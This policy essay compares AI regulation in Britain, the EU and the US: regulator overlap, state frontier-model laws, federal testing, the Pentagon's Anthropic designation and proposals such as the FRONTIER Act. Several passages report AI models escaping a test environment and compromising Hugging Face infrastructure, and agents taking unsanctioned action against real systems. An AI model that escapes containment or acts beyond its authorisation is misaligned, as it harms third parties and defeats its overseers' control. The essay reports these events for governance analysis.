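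The Grok cases also show the value of overlap between regulators. If Britain had made Ofcom the only regulator for harmful AI images, nobody could have investigated stand-alone Grok in February 2026. The ICO could investigate it because the law it enforces applies a different test. Two regulators with different tests are less likely to both miss a product, although the company has to answer more questions. The overlap is easiest to justify where each regulator can order something the other cannot, and hardest where both want the same assessment in different formats.

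### Slow cases

None of these laws has produced quick decisions. Nine months after opening an urgent case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had narrowed its investigation. It had warned that investigations typically take months. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a first fine of €120 million, for breaches such as misleading verification badges. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case.

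Legislation was slow as well. Ofcom described the gap for stand-alone chatbots in December 2025, Parliament created a power to close it in April 2026, and regulations will not reach Parliament until 2027. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects the original Act, passed in October 2023, to be fully in force only by mid-2027.

Part of the delay comes from procedures that protect the companies. Ofcom has to give X its evidence and a full chance to reply before it decides, and a court can later review the decision. X can afford to appeal a fine, and the fine is more likely to survive if Ofcom has followed its procedure. The Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic, but without publishing its evidence.

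An unfinished investigation can also change a company's behavior. X said in January that it had introduced measures against the images, and it fixed its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. The age checks are better evidence of Ofcom's influence, because in January X was also under pressure from the press, the public and several governments.

Regulators can sometimes get a quick result by asking a court for a temporary order. In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the authority ended the case the next month after X made the commitment permanent. Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a service or payment firms stop dealing with it, but only in the most serious cases. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to do so routinely,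 because blocking a whole social network would also cut off much lawful speech.

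## Who supervises frontier models in the United States

No federal agency has a general power to stop an American company from training or releasing a frontier model. Mark and Scher (2025) make the legal case for this in *Governing AI R&D*. They accept that agencies can regulate uses of AI, as the Federal Aviation Administration can in aircraft development and the Food and Drug Administration can in medical devices. But they argue that "no agency has the authority to implement upstream restrictions on frontier AI", such as limits on publishing a model's weights or selling access to it.

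Their argument relies on the major questions doctrine. Because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, they expect a court to treat a power to license frontier models as a major question. They expect the court to then look for clear authorization from Congress, which no existing statute provides. A new statute would not have to list every restriction, but it would have to make clear that it covered restrictions of this kind.

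Mark and Scher concede that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. In June 2026, an export directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, although the directive formally restricted only foreign persons and no court ruled on it.

Existing law gives the government more power to demand information about a model, or to punish its maker after harm, than to block the model. The FTC can order companies to answer questions under Section 6(b), as it did with the makers of companion chatbots, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Prosecutors, state attorneys general and injured people can go to court. But no federal law requires a company to tell the FTC that it has started training a model, so the agency has to know what to ask and when.

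### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They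 must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

Every frontier developer in California, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

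New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration. The act has the same $500 million revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

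None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped it in amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

SB 53 restricts releases indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a company has promised not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, releasing one anyway violates the law. But the company writes that promise and can change it, as long as it publishes its reasons. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

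The state laws are weakest on accidents that happen before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. It adds that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

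Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company whose model breaks into someone else's servers and hurts nobody may therefore have nothing to report, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites research that found the law does not require companies to report near misses and has no way of adding up related incidents that are each too small to count. The paper also mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

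### Federal testing by invitation

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

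All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but it leaves agencies' other powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

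The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order's definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. This would take longer, but it would address the objection and still leave the final decision to cleared officials.

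The federal government was already testing models before the order. Under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could examine their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. NIST can publish standards but, as Mark and Scher point out, cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The main federal testing center began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

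### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026, AI executives met President Trump at the White House and agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. The document leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

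CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the standards are voluntary. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed much of the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path towards self-regulation that leaves some questions unanswered.

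Breaking the promise could still have legal consequences. If a signatory falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its models, the FTC could treat this as deception under Section 5, and state attorneys general have similar laws. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. But this FTC power covers only what a company says about its audits, so a company that openly abandoned the commitment would probably not be deceiving anyone.

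### The Defense Production Act

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on securing supplies for national defense. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations used in training. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

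Nobody had challenged the order in court by then, so its legal basis remains untested. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to provide information. Supporters of using it on AI argue that officials cannot plan for national defense without knowing what the industry can do. Critics answer that Congress wrote the law to secure supplies, but Biden used it to prevent future dangers from AI.

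Mark and Scher find no other power in the act that would let the government stop a release. The President can put defense orders ahead of private contracts, which might let the government get cloud computing before other customers. He can also forbid people to hoard scarce materials. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but a company can copy model weights at will. A reporting duty fits the act better than a licence does, because these powers help the government obtain things and a limit on release would keep a model from other people. A future President could try to revive the duty without new legislation, but would have to expect a lawsuit.

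### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Federal agencies also have power as customers. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

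The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. HSF Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

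The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. But the appeals court's reasoning might justify designating almost any developer, since every developer that updates a model or adjusts its safeguards can influence how the model behaves.

Even so, a designation restricts what the government and its contractors buy. It does not let the Pentagon stop Anthropic from training a model or selling it to the public, though losing customers may pressure the company. The Pentagon also used the designation against a company that wanted more limits on how its model was used, so it is a poor example of safety regulation.

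### One model at four stages

Suppose it is February 2027 and Congress has passed no new AI law. The company behind Pip, which earns $2 billion a year and does business in all three states, trains a new model with a trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model in California.

| Stage | Who can demand information | Who can block it | Who can punish the company |
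|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The FTC or a congressional committee, if it thinks to ask | Nobody | Nobody, unless the company breaks some other law |
| Internal use | California, through summaries of risk assessments; all three states, after a sufficiently serious incident | Nobody has a specific power to do so | State attorneys general, for example if the company hides an incident it must report |
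| Release | Everyone, through the report the company has to publish; federal testers, if the company agrees | Nobody, for the model as a whole; the FDA, for a version that diagnoses disease; Commerce, for foreign access, if its reading of export law is right | State attorneys general, for breaking the frontier laws; the FTC, for lying about safety tests |
| After harm | The states, through incident reports; the FTC, prosecutors and courts, through legal demands | A court, if the company's conduct is unlawful | The FTC, other agencies, state attorneys general and injured people, each under their own laws |

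An American company that plans to sell a frontier model in Europe must notify the EU's AI Office, so European officials may learn about the model before any American regulator does.

American authorities have the most power after harm has occurred, which is how the United States has often regulated new technology. Mark and Scher note that Congress created the FAA after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting could be a mistake with AI, because people might not be able to recover from an accident involving a system more intelligent than they are. Their argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a model's weights. Stopping sales, as a court could do with a defective chatbot, wouldn't recover weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

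### Leaving it to the sector agencies

One option is to keep the current system, in which each agency regulates AI in its own field. The best argument for this is expertise. The FDA knows how to judge a diagnostic tool and bank supervisors know how to judge a loan model, and neither has to decide how dangerous a model is apart from its use. Developers also wouldn't face a new regulator whose rules might be obsolete within a year.

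Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States, including the EU, where no company trains frontier models. They looked for risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and recorded missing rules as well as existing ones. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law.

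Existing agencies and sector laws provided most of the supervision. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most duties fell on people and firms that these bodies already supervised, such as platforms and companies that deploy AI. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as they addressed its capabilities. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

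Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement under such prohibitions "waits on harm". Every product built on a model has abilities the model gained in training, so an agency that sees only one product may miss a danger they all share. But the comparison with the United States is imperfect, because most of these governments cannot license companies in California and so have little choice. The United States can regulate the companies where they build their models, so it has less reason to accept the same limits.

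### A new agency

Congress could instead create an agency with power over frontier models. The agency could work like the FAA, which certifies an aircraft's design and then its production, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which separately permits the construction and the operation of a reactor. The best argument for a new agency is that it would have explicit authority and could build its own expertise. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, so the government would not have to discover any danger itself.

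The main objection to requiring approval before release is that it would be slow. Mark and Scher support such approval but warn that creating an agency could take years. The agency's rules would usually have to go through public comment, and courts would strike down any that were arbitrary. By the time a rule got through this process, developers might be building models that the agency's tests no longer measured well. Congress could exempt some rules from the usual procedure, but companies would then have less protection against bad rules.

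The First Amendment would be another problem. Mark and Scher think that it probably protects the algorithms in a model but not the weights, and that a court could treat a licensing requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. Courts can accept such a requirement if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt and open to judicial review, and the government has to justify a refusal. A licensing requirement would therefore be much more vulnerable to challenge if the agency had unlimited discretion to refuse than if it had to apply a published test by a short deadline.

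Some proposals would build on the federal testing center. An earlier draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have moved the center out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and put it in charge of transparency rules and outside verifiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Another plan would require the center to test every frontier model before release without letting it block any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes that plan because a developer could release its model if the center missed a deadline, so an understaffed center would have almost no effect. However, the institute thinks the government might be able to run the tests itself faster than a new market of private assessors could, because there are only about five frontier companies.

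### An industry body under federal oversight

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in July 2026. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision. Frontier companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

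Most people who know how to test frontier models work in the industry. A body funded by companies could pay them well and change its tests without waiting for Congress.

One objection is that the companies would be paying their own examiners. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid capture by having more public governors than industry ones, but the council notes that concerns remain. It proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and that the industry pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

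An industry body would also need legislation. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law generally requires them to join. Without a comparable statute, an AI body could expel a company that refused a test, but it could not keep that company's model off the market.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed proposal before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

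| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that have trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Let a licensed outside organization continuously assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

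The bill would also close the gap Mark and Scher describe, at least for emergencies. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order could come sooner but would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The company could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These safeguards resemble those courts look for in a prior restraint, so the power would have a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

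The sponsors' best argument is that the bill would set uniform national rules and put most of the burden on the few companies that can bear it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a patchwork of state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers, which would displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

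The main objection is that the emergency power would be hard to use. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that companies would have to report many incidents in which nobody was hurt, including any loss of control over a model, but the government could act only on large ones. A repeat of the Hugging Face incident would probably be reportable, but the Secretary could not suspend the model without finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, for which the bill uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. If the Secretary decided not to act, states would no longer have their own frontier laws to use.

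The definitions have weaknesses too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This would be a problem if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute. Because the upper tiers depend on both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier. Its models might be as dangerous as any other developer's, but it would be subject only to emergency orders and would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

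The outside verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test even if many people would consider its risk unacceptable.

The bill has made little progress since the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). There was no sign of a committee vote by early December. The bill will die when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They may find more interest then, because Democrats won both houses in November and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

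### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to step in earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

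These proposals go further than the framework his company published in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against overly broad regulatory power. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework would have applied to companies that exceeded 10^25 operations and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending threshold would have included a laboratory that spent billions on research but had no revenue.

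The best argument for giving regulators power over training is that a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and thieves could steal a model's weights at any time after training. A waiting period would also give evaluators time to examine a strong model before its developer used it to build a stronger one.

The most common objection is that such rules would protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and a three-month delay more easily than a new competitor can. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June framework would spare small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. That is a reason to keep the tests short and cheap,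 but the danger may still be real.

Officials would also find it hard to decide which training runs to block. Before a run starts, they would have little evidence beyond the planned amount of compute, the data and the results from earlier models, so a company could reasonably call a refusal speculative. The government could make a better case during training if it tested partly trained versions of the model and stopped the run when one crossed a published limit.
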